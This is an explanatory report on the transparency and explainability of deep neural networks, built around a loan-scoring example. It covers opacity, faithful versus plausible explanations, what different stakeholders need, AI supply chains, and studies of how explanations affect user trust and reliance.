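# Transparency and explainability of deep neural networks for users and developers, and the limits of what people can understand

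## What do transparency and explainability mean, and why are deep neural networks hard to explain?

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use them to evaluate loans, hospitals use them to help diagnose disease, and many people now consult chatbots that run on them. Transparency is the availability of information about such a system, including its data, design, tests, internals and records of use, to someone entitled to it. Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for the system's outputs or workings in terms that a given person understands.

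With most machines, an engineer who has the plans can usually explain why the machine did what it did. The developers of a deep neural network, meaning the people or companies that build, train and repair it, have access to every number inside it but often still cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Philosophers and engineers call such systems opaque, or black boxes. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) counts this opacity as one reason it is hard to settle whether people may base their beliefs on AI output.

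### How a network computes

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. A photograph enters as the brightness of its pixels, and a loan application as figures such as income and debts. The network consists of neurons, computing units that each output a single number. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and, in most networks, adds a constant. In a very common design, it then replaces a negative sum with zero, which is written max(0, a), where a is the sum. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next, and a network is "deep" when it has many layers.

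Here is a complete network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons in the middle and one output, y:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The network has six weights: 1 and −1 for the first neuron, −1 and 1 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the output. If the inputs are 7 and 3, the first neuron gives 7 − 3 = 4. The second gives 3 − 7 = −4, which becomes 0 because it is negative, so the output is 4. If the inputs are 3 and 7, the neurons swap roles and the output is again 4. If both inputs are 5, the output is 0. The network computes the distance between any two numbers, because one neuron outputs the difference between the larger and the smaller, and the other outputs 0. Without the step that replaces negative numbers with 0, the output would be (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x1), which is always 0.

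We can now describe the network either as a list of six weights with instructions for combining them or as "the distance between two numbers". The list is enough to calculate any output, but someone could calculate many outputs without noticing that each one is the distance between the two inputs. Explaining the network means getting from the list to the phrase, which takes a minute in this case.

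### Weights that nobody chose

A person picked those six weights, but in practice a training program sets them. The developer starts with random weights and a large set of examples with known answers. For each example in turn, the program runs it through the network, measures the error, works out how a slight change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it.

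Suppose training has produced the distance network, except that the first neuron multiplies x1 by 0.5 instead of 1. For the inputs 7 and 3, the network outputs 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, but the right answer is 4. Raising the faulty weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.07, so the training program raises it. But changing the weight on x2 from −1 to −0.99 also raises the output, by 0.03, so the program raises that weight too, although −1 was correct, and corrections from later examples have to reverse that change. The final weights result from a very long run of such corrections, and no one decides at any point what a weight is for.

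In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company that develops large models, contrasts large AI systems with ordinary software. A character in a video game speaks a line because a human programmed it. Large AI systems are "grown more than they are built," a phrase Amodei borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions of growth, but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain. A trained network also lacks the variable names and comments that programmers put in conventional code to help the next programmer understand it.

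Deep neural networks are also hard to explain because they are so large. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a widely used network for classifying images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than three hundred years to check a single label. Printed at five hundred to a page, the parameters would fill 100,000 pages. Modern language models are thousands of times larger. They have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*.

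A deep network's size would matter less if each part made sense by itself. In a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, a reader can follow one case from the top and see the reason for each step. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) points out that nobody can do this with a deep network, because the effect of any one part depends on how it interacts with the others. A weight of 0.37 in the twentieth layer means nothing until one knows what the neurons it connects respond to, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things (researchers call the likely cause superposition). The network's computation also has no short description like "the distance between two numbers". Developers tend to use deep networks for tasks where nobody knows how to write the rule down, so they have no known rule to check the weights against.

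Gilpin and colleagues accept that, for a self-contained program like a neural network, revealing all the operations and parameters is always a perfectly complete explanation. They observe that it is difficult for an explanation to be both complete, meaning that it accurately describes how the system operates, and simple enough for a person to follow. A printout of every weight and operation shows which calculation produced an output, but a loan applicant who asks why they were turned down wants a different kind of explanation.

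Neural networks are not always harder to read than other models. Anyone can read the distance network, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. Lipton also noted that people are not transparent in this sense either, since the reasons they give for their decisions seem unlikely to describe the algorithms their brains use.

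### Explaining one output, explaining the whole model

An explanation of one output is called local, and an explanation of how the model behaves across all its inputs is called global. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) applies this distinction to machine learning in general. When the distance network gives 4 for the inputs 7 and 3, a local explanation is that the first number is larger by 4, and that raising it further would raise the output. A reader can easily mistake this for a general rule, but it is false for the inputs 3 and 7, where raising the first number lowers the output. Local explanations are much easier to find for a large network, because the model's behaviour near any single input may be fairly simple even when its overall behaviour is not. An affected person, someone the system helps to make a decision about, usually wants to know about one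 decision, while a developer looking for a fault may need to understand the whole model.

One way to get an explanation is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, such as a short list of rules. Lipton's test is whether a person could take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable can vary, but human limits keep the range narrow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once. The experiments in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) capped the depth of decision trees so that a person could take in the whole tree.

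The other route is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training for a model that is not itself readable. It may be a heat map marking the regions of a photograph that mattered, a few highlighted words in a text, or a second, simpler model that imitates the first. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes designs that fall in between, in which the network is built to output an explanation with each answer. These networks are still too large to follow, so they are not interpretable models in the sense used here.

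A person can read a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the world from it. Lipton gives the example of a simple model that predicts flu risk from a list of facts about a patient. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the list also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Anyone can read the weight, and it describes the model correctly, but someone who took it as the effect of vaccination on flu risk could be badly wrong.

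### Faithfulness

A post hoc explanation can be clear and convincing but still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper gives the worrying example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at it. An explanation that made no sense would be less misleading because it would make the judge suspicious.

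Matching the model's outputs does not settle the matter. Consider a second small network, for inputs that are zero or more:

g1 = max(0, x1)

g2 = max(0, x2)

g3 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = g1 − g2 + 2 × g3

The second network gives 3 − 7 + 8 = 4 for 3 and 7, and 7 − 3 + 0 = 4 for 7 and 3. It also computes the distance for every pair of numbers. The explanation "one neuron measures how far the first number exceeds the second, another measures the reverse, and the network adds them" is exactly right for the first network. It also predicts every output of the second network, but no neuron there measures how far the first number exceeds the second. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. These two networks are a counterexample at the level of neurons.

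Rudin gives a more serious example, about models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. These models mostly use age and criminal history, and do not use race directly. Because race is correlated with both in the data, someone could build an imitation that predicts from race, agrees with the original most of the time, and yields the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That explanation might accurately summarize the original model's predictions, but it would be false about how the model calculates them, and a lawyer who relied on it would challenge the wrong thing.

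Rudin concludes that post hoc explanations of this kind "must be wrong" somewhere, since one that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, and that people should stop calling them explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg start from nearly the same premise, that an approximation loses information, but argue that if perfect faithfulness is out of reach, proving yet another method imperfect achieves little. They want researchers to measure whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. They apply the same standard to models whose makers call them inherently interpretable. Some researchers had treated attention, a component that weights the parts of an input, as a built-in explanation, but later tests cast doubt on this. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree seems more workable, provided that whoever supplies an explanation has some evidence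 of how faithful it is.

### The same words in other hands

These terms have other senses in the literature. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and researchers treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable, as do Jacovi and Goldberg. Gilpin and colleagues consider explainability more demanding than interpretability, because an explainable system must also be able to answer questions and withstand an audit. *Transparent AI* (2025) uses "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision.

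The meaning of "transparency" varies more. Lipton uses the word for a person's understanding of how a model works, which is close to what an interpretable model offers. Ras and colleagues use it for the degree to which an explanation makes an outcome understandable. This report's usage is closest to that of *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), where transparency means openness, including disclosed parameters and visible filters on inputs and outputs.

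Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that the terminology is still inconsistent, so agreement does not seem close. This confusion causes practical problems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which deals with software that reads tissue samples, gives the example of a regulator asking what a claim about a model means. A vendor who promises a "transparent" product may be offering the model's weights, a heat map or a three-line rule. The rest of this report uses the terms as defined above, even where a source uses them differently.

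### Three kinds of opacity, and what disclosure can cure

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and form of the computation. The distinction is useful because political demands are usually for disclosure, which affects each source very differently.

Publishing a model removes only one barrier to understanding it, which is secrecy. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict rearrest, is proprietary. Rudin notes that the score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must somehow factor that in themselves, and many may not know this. If the model were published, a judge could see the omission directly.

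Disclosure only partly helps people who lack technical knowledge. Someone who has never seen the expression max(0, a) cannot read the distance network, even though it is three lines long and fully disclosed. A page of teaching or a friend who knows the notation would fix that. Disclosure is necessary because an expert can interpret for others only what the owner has released, but someone still has to do the interpreting.

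Both remedies leave the scale and form of the computation unchanged. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats opacity as relative to the observer, so a model may be opaque to a member of the public but understandable to a specialist. Very large networks are opaque to specialists too. A developer has full access to its own model and employs people who know the mathematics, yet Amodei admits that the people who build these models cannot explain in any detail why one of them, asked to summarize a company's accounts, picks one word over another. A law that forced the developer to publish the model's weights would let outside researchers help look for an explanation, but would not itself provide one.

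## Who needs to know what about an AI system?

Published weights help only the people who can work with them, so an organisation that wants to be open about a network has to decide what to tell whom. Users, who work with the system's output, often need different information from developers and from operators, the organisations that run the system and are responsible for its use. A common view is that users need only a basic account, while developers and operators need to know much more. This is partly right, since a loan officer with twenty cases to settle by Friday has no time to study a network's weights, but it overlooks differences in the kind of information each group needs.

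The division goes back to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, programs that imitated specialists in fields such as medicine and geology by applying rules that people had written down. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), developers soon wanted explanations to verify that these systems were working correctly, while users wanted assurance that they could trust the outputs. Because the rules were explicit, a system could easily print a trace of its reasoning, but developers often found the traces too complex to interpret. Users could make little of them because the program did not reason in steps that a doctor or a geologist would recognise. Researchers had to rebuild the systems' stores of knowledge to make the steps recognisable, and by the time they managed it the boom in expert systems was effectively over.

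Software engineers draw a related distinction between verification, "building the system right", and validation, "building the right system". Preece and colleagues suggest that developers lean towards verification and users towards validation, though they admit they may be overgeneralising. For a network that scores loan applications, verification means checking whether it estimates the chance of repayment correctly, while validation means considering whether the bank should base its decisions on that estimate.

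### One refused loan, five questions

Suppose a bank buys a deep neural network from a software company. The network takes sixty figures about an applicant, such as income, debts and late payments, and produces a score from 0 to 100. The bank normally refuses anyone who scores below 70, though a loan officer can overrule the score. One applicant scores 64, and at least five parties have questions.

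| Who | What they ask | What would answer them |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant (affected person) | Why did you refuse me, and what could I change? | The main reasons, the facts the network used, a change that would have led to approval, and a way to appeal |
| Loan officer (user) | Should I follow this score or overrule it? | The facts that drove the score, relevant facts the network never received, and how often it errs on similar applicants |
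| Bank (operator) | Does the network work for our customers, is it lawful, and is it getting worse? | Tests on the bank's own past loans, records of scores and repayments, and notice of every change to the model |
| Developer | Where does the network go wrong, and how do we fix it? | Errors sorted by type of applicant, the training data, the internals, and freedom to rerun cases with altered inputs |
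| Regulator | Does the bank treat applicants lawfully overall, and who is answerable? | Results across groups of applicants, documents on data and design, and independent tests |

The applicant could start with a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rejected borrower who learns that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan. If x is the applicant's data, f the decision and d a measure of distance, the method searches for the case c that minimizes d(x, c) while f(c) differs from f(x). The nearest approved case may be someone six years younger, which an applicant can't act on, so whoever sets up the method usually has to restrict it to figures that an applicant can change.

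*Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) also discusses a refused loan, and points out that the factors behind the refusal might include the applicant's gender or ethnicity. A method that considers only figures the applicant can change would leave these out, although the applicant would badly want to know about them. Even a single applicant may therefore need two explanations of the same refusal, one for planning the next application and one for deciding whether to complain.

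The loan officer gets little from either. They already know that a richer applicant would have scored higher, but they need to find out whether 64 is a fair score. If the applicant has just started a better-paid job and the network received only last year's income, the officer should perhaps overrule it, but "$5,000 more income" doesn't indicate that.

A developer can learn little from a single refused loan. Suppose the network scores self-employed people too low because the training data contained few of them. Every refused plumber could receive an accurate counterfactual, such as the income at which the bank would have approved the loan, and the developer would still miss the fault until someone sorted the errors by occupation. The developer's evidence, such as error rates over thousands of test cases, would not help the plumber decide what to do next. It may not be enough for the bank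 either, if the developer tested the network on city dwellers and the bank lends mostly to farmers.

A regulator has to look at the pattern across applicants and at who is responsible for it. McDermid, Jia and colleagues argue in *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021) that explanation methods describe what a model does but do not justify it. A method may show that the network gives weight to an applicant's postcode. The immediate cause is that postcodes improved its accuracy on past loans, but somebody decided to include them in the data, and that person or their employer has to defend the choice. McDermid and colleagues also list courts, insurers and accident investigators among those who may want explanations. An earlier scheme by some of Preece's group includes the people whose data trained the system, here the bank's past borrowers.

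### One explanation for everyone, or several

Preece and colleagues asked whether a single package with three layers could serve all these people, with each recipient opening the layer they need. Traceability would tie the explanation to the model's internal states, to show that the system "did the thing right". For the refused applicant, it might record which inputs lowered the score inside the network. Justification would put this into terms a user can judge, for instance that late payments lowered the score and are a sensible ground for caution. Assurance would go beyond the single case and refer to policy. The bank might show that two applicants who differ only in neighbourhood receive the same score.

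The proposal is attractive because each layer is linked to the one beneath it. Without the links, the bank could give the applicant a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the network computed. But the links can only be as good as the methods for interpreting a network's internals, and Preece and colleagues warn that many of these methods are unstable or unreliable. They did not report building the package, but illustrated it with a system that recognises gorillas in photographs.

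Gilpin and colleagues distinguish "inside" explanations, which help people in the field debug and validate a model, from "outside" explanations, which tell the public why an output happened and how it could have been different. In 2019 they judged that the methods available for deep networks gave only inside explanations. A method for identifying the information in a network might reveal that certain neurons track the length of an applicant's credit history, without showing whether that affected the decision to refuse the application. They require outside explanations to be true to the model and understandable to people without technical training. By that standard, explanations for the public are harder to produce than those for developers, although the phrase "a basic account" suggests the opposite.

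It remains unclear how explanations help people get what they want. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) describe the steps for five groups, which match the rows of the table above. An explanation method provides information, the information improves someone's understanding, and that understanding helps satisfy an interest. The setting affects how well this works. A designer should therefore start with the interest, then work out what understanding and information it requires. If the applicant's interest is fairness, they need to understand how the network treats people like them compared with others. Even an accurate list of the three factors that counted most against them would not show them this.

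Langer and colleagues also distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and making it fair. An explanation can show that a system is unfair, but someone still has to change the network. Their long table of interests makes their evidence look stronger than it is. They collected 29 interests from more than 100 publications, most of which only asserted that explanations would help. Where a publication didn't say who held an interest, they decided themselves, mostly by common sense.

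A more basic objection is to classifying people by role. Preece and colleagues' category of "users" includes an insurance company's staff, director and clients, who need different explanations. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that such labels, and scales from novice to expert, hide what people know and what they are trying to do. It distinguishes between formal knowledge (from study), instrumental knowledge (from using tools) and personal knowledge (from experience). Each kind can be about machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting.

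Two loan officers in the same branch may benefit from different information about a neural network. One has lent to farmers for twenty years and knows that a farm's income arrives in a few large payments. The other joined last month with a degree in statistics. If the explanation includes the monthly income figures, the experienced officer may notice that the network has penalised an ordinary gap between harvests. The new officer may miss this but make better use of an error rate. Both may be unaware of how the local lending records came about. Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it leaves out history such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often along racial lines.

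People in different roles can also share a goal. Most schemes list debugging as something developers want, yet a loan officer who knows farming might find the fault first. Lawyers and activists may want to contest a refusal as much as the applicant does. This objection to sorting people by role seems right, but a bank can't examine each employee's knowledge before it designs a screen. Roles remain a sensible first guess because they largely determine what a person can do with an answer, since a loan officer, for example, can overrule the score but can't retrain the network.

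### Who gets explanations in practice

Early deployments of explanation methods served developers far better than anyone else. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and around thirty described how such methods were being used. The explanations went mainly to machine-learning engineers, who used them to check models before release. All the deployed methods that interviewees reported were local, meaning that they explained individual predictions rather than the model as a whole.

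In one case, which resembles the loan example, a firm helped financial institutions explain credit-risk models with Shapley values, a form of feature attribution based on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's gains among its members. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed the explanations to check that the model relied on the same features as a person would. Loan officers could also see them, and customer support staff could use them to tell a customer, say, that age accounted for 55% of a decision. The firm hoped eventually to show the explanations directly to applicants but had not done so. It had found that a rival method, LIME, gave explanations that clashed with human intuition. Comparing explanations with intuition tests their plausibility, and it could lead an analyst to reject a faithful explanation of a model that had learned something strange. Analysts ought to catch such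 models.

Organisations kept explanations in-house because the explanations often disagreed with specialists' judgement, and some took too long to compute or risked exposing private data. Many organisations also had no clear idea why they wanted an explanation. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, a commentary on this and similar research, adds that engineers may have too little incentive to share what they learn about a model's faults. Another interview study, *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), found that practitioners also used interpretability to build trust between colleagues. In a bank, for example, data scientists might use it to persuade risk managers.

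Bhatt and colleagues' interviews are now old, and most of the organisations they interviewed belonged to one non-profit partnership on AI. Later work does not show that explanation methods have become routine, even among engineers. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, most of which recommend articles to individual readers. No organisation reported using explanation algorithms for any purpose, although one participant guessed that the engineers there "probably use everything". Some engineers debugged by picking a few readers and checking their recommendations by hand. Three organisations had internal dashboards that helped editors see what the system was doing. Several participants doubted that readers wanted explanations, and one recalled a single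 enquiry in the first year, from a student. This is poor evidence about what someone refused a loan wants, because a reader who gets a dull article loses very little.

People who use chatbots seem to want more transparency than they get. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of end-users felt that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. All three groups cared most about accuracy and privacy when using AI tools. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a tool works, which gives some support to the simple split.

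What people wanted to know depended on the task as well as their role. The share of end-users who wanted a statement of the system's limits rose from 12% for a low-stakes question to 44% for one about health. One of the largest unmet wants was a rating of the system's confidence in each answer. On a 100-point scale, its importance to end-users exceeded its reported availability by 55 points, compared with about 30 points for the other groups. A confidence rating takes a second to read, but to produce a reliable one for loan scores, the developer would have to compare thousands of past scores with what the borrowers later did. The user's basic account can therefore depend on a great deal of work by others.

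The survey measured what people believed was available. Only 29% of end-users, compared with 73% of builders, knew of system cards, in which developers document a system's data, limits and risks. Of the 400 respondents, 121 did not know whether independent audits existed. Smith and colleagues excluded "don't know" answers from their availability figures, but some of the gap may still come from users not finding information that exists.

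People name different needs in interviews than in surveys. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 71 people at ten companies that build or use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They included lawyers and product managers, whom earlier studies had mostly ignored. Of the 71, 53% mentioned design decisions and 47% mentioned the reasons behind an output, but only 2% mentioned confidence ratings. People may not think to ask for something even if they rate it highly in a survey.

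### Developers who cannot look inside

Many developers now build on models that belong to someone else, so the simple split's assumption that developers can inspect what they build does not always hold. Suppose the software company rents a language model from a larger firm to read applicants' bank statements and score how stable their income is. The company is still the developer of the loan network, but it is a user of the language model. Like the loan officer, it must decide when to rely on an output without being able to inspect the model that produced it. *Tracing the Data Trail* reports that major makers of language models keep their training data and methods secret.

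When the bank asks for an explanation, the software company has to combine its own account with whatever the larger firm provides. Suppose the larger firm estimates that each month without income lowers the stability figure by 5 points, and the software company estimates that each point of stability adds 0.4 points to the loan score. Multiplying these estimates gives a loss of 2 points on the loan score for each month without income. If both estimates are 20% too high, the combined figure is 44% too high. Adding a third model with the same error would make it 73% too high.

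Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, proved a general version of this. Under certain assumptions about random errors, the expected error of a combined explanation can grow exponentially with the number of models in the chain. They also simulated chains of small neural networks and found that combined explanations differed more from ones computed from the whole chain at once as the chains grew longer and wider. A person following the combined explanation would consistently have to change more about themselves to reverse a decision than one following the whole-chain explanation. The networks were tiny and the data artificial, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a real bank. Instead of relying on the larger firm's account, the software company could query that firm's model hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation, but Hopkins and colleagues estimate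 that this could multiply its costs by several orders of magnitude.

Choosing a fully open language model would only partly help. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that training is too expensive, and varies too much from run to run, for a user to confirm that the published data and code produced the model. A government auditor has the same problem and could approve data that was never used to train the model.

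The bank at the end of the chain may not know what to ask for. Several operators whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed recognised that they did not know what harms AI systems could cause, and so could not request the relevant information. Balayn and colleagues conclude that asking people what they need is not enough to settle what companies should disclose. A bank might never think to ask whether the language model can handle statements from foreign banks, and an applicant who has never heard of the language model cannot ask about it.

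## Do explanations help users trust AI systems when they should?

Suppose the bank now shows its loan officers a short explanation beside each applicant's score. The bank probably hopes this will make officers trust the network more. More trust helps when the network scores an applicant correctly but does harm when it doesn't, so explanations need to help officers tell these cases apart.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis review 22 experiments on this subject and distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is observable behaviour, such as refusing a loan because the network's score was 64. A loan officer may distrust the network but still rely on it because a manager questions officers whenever they overrule a score. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, so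 a network that predicts repayment well is trustworthy even if every officer ignores it.

### Why more trust is not the goal

The network can be right or wrong about an applicant, and the officer can follow it or overrule it.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User follows** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance: the user lets a mistake through |
| **User overrules** | Underreliance: the user wastes good advice | Appropriate reliance: the user catches a mistake |

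Suppose the network is right about 80 of 100 applicants. The loan officer can only approve or refuse each one, so overruling a wrong recommendation produces a correct decision. An officer who follows 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and 6 of the 20 wrong ones therefore makes 72 + 14 = 86 correct decisions. If a persuasive explanation leads the officer to follow every recommendation, the total falls to 80. If a news story about biased algorithms makes the officer suspicious, and they follow only 50 of the correct recommendations and 2 of the wrong ones, it falls to 50 + 18 = 68.

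In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors sometimes accepted wrong advice from a simulated AI and sometimes rejected correct advice. They diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, first alone and then with the AI's advice. After each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The AI was right about 71% of the time and the doctors about 74% of the time on their own, so they had no good reason to defer to it or dismiss it. These figures are correlations, so they are consistent with trust causing the errors but don't prove it.

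How often users agree with an AI is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. If the officer and the network would both have refused the same applicant, their agreement doesn't show whether the network influenced the officer. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore recorded each person's answer before and after the advice. Researchers can then calculate how often people who started with a wrong answer switched when the AI was right, and how often people who started with a right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. An explanation that improves judgement should raise at least one of these rates without lowering the other. If it raises the first and lowers the second, it has mostly made the AI more persuasive.

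### What the averages show

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled the results of 90 studies. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), using a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.194 (0.174 to 0.210), but the difference is too small to matter.

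Squaring the correlation between explainability and trust gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with variation in the other, which here is about 4%. If both follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people in the more explainable half of cases would show above-average trust, compared with 44 of every 100 in the other half. The paper's abstract describes the correlation as moderate, but its main text calls it weak, which fits the scale the paper uses.

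The narrow interval describes only the average. About 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Judging by the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in any one setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to just under 0.4, so a bank can't tell from the average how much an explanation would affect its officers.

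The correlation also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and an explanation that raised trust in a faulty system would increase the correlation as much as one that raised trust in a good system. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who already trust a system judge its explanations more favorably.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on whether people choose more accurately between set options when an AI explains its advice. People with explained AI did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). They did better than people with unexplained AI by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants).

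The average person who saw an AI's answers with explanations would therefore outscore about 70% of people working alone, but only about 54% of people who saw the answers without explanations. The 70% figure includes the benefit of seeing the answers, so it doesn't show how much the explanations help.

Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated the studies for risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation or the exclusion of many participants. The advantage over unexplained AI was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure dropped to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15, and was no longer statistically significant. The effect differed little between types of explanation (0.11 for feature attributions such as Shapley values, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals),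 and these differences could easily be due to chance.

Explanations may have an average effect near zero because they help in some cases and do harm in others, rather than because they do nothing. Experiments that separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong mostly support this.

### Explanations that persuade

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let them go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% if the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue.

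Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty explanations affect trust in a diet app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group with empty explanations and ten in the group with real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Even the empty explanations therefore seem to have affected people's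 choices, although the groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues could only describe the pattern.

Bad explanations do not always increase trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations were weak and made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. Perhaps people could judge these explanations for themselves. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch misses the dog in a photograph, and many people have opinions about Eurovision songs, but few can check an app's claims about nutrition. If so, empty explanations are most dangerous when users know least about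 the subject. Nourani and colleagues' result also suggests that people could trust an accurate network too little if its reasons seem strange to them.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI had been much more accurate than the people in many earlier experiments that had favoured explanations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with an explained AI 75%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results, and using the AI alone would have worked better still.

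Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 users judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve on the automatic ones.

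For the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But for the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, explanations improved accuracy by 5% over showing only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing a few obvious errors, participants learned to discount the AI, however convincing its explanations were.

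Newer systems let users ask questions, which should help if explanations fail because they answer the wrong question. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups also had either a dashboard with five explanation methods or one of three chat interfaces that offered the same methods. Two of the chat interfaces followed fixed rules, and the third used a large language model.

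| What people had besides the advice | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Rule-based chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Rule-based chat that steered users to evaluate the advice | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 11% | 48% | 63% |

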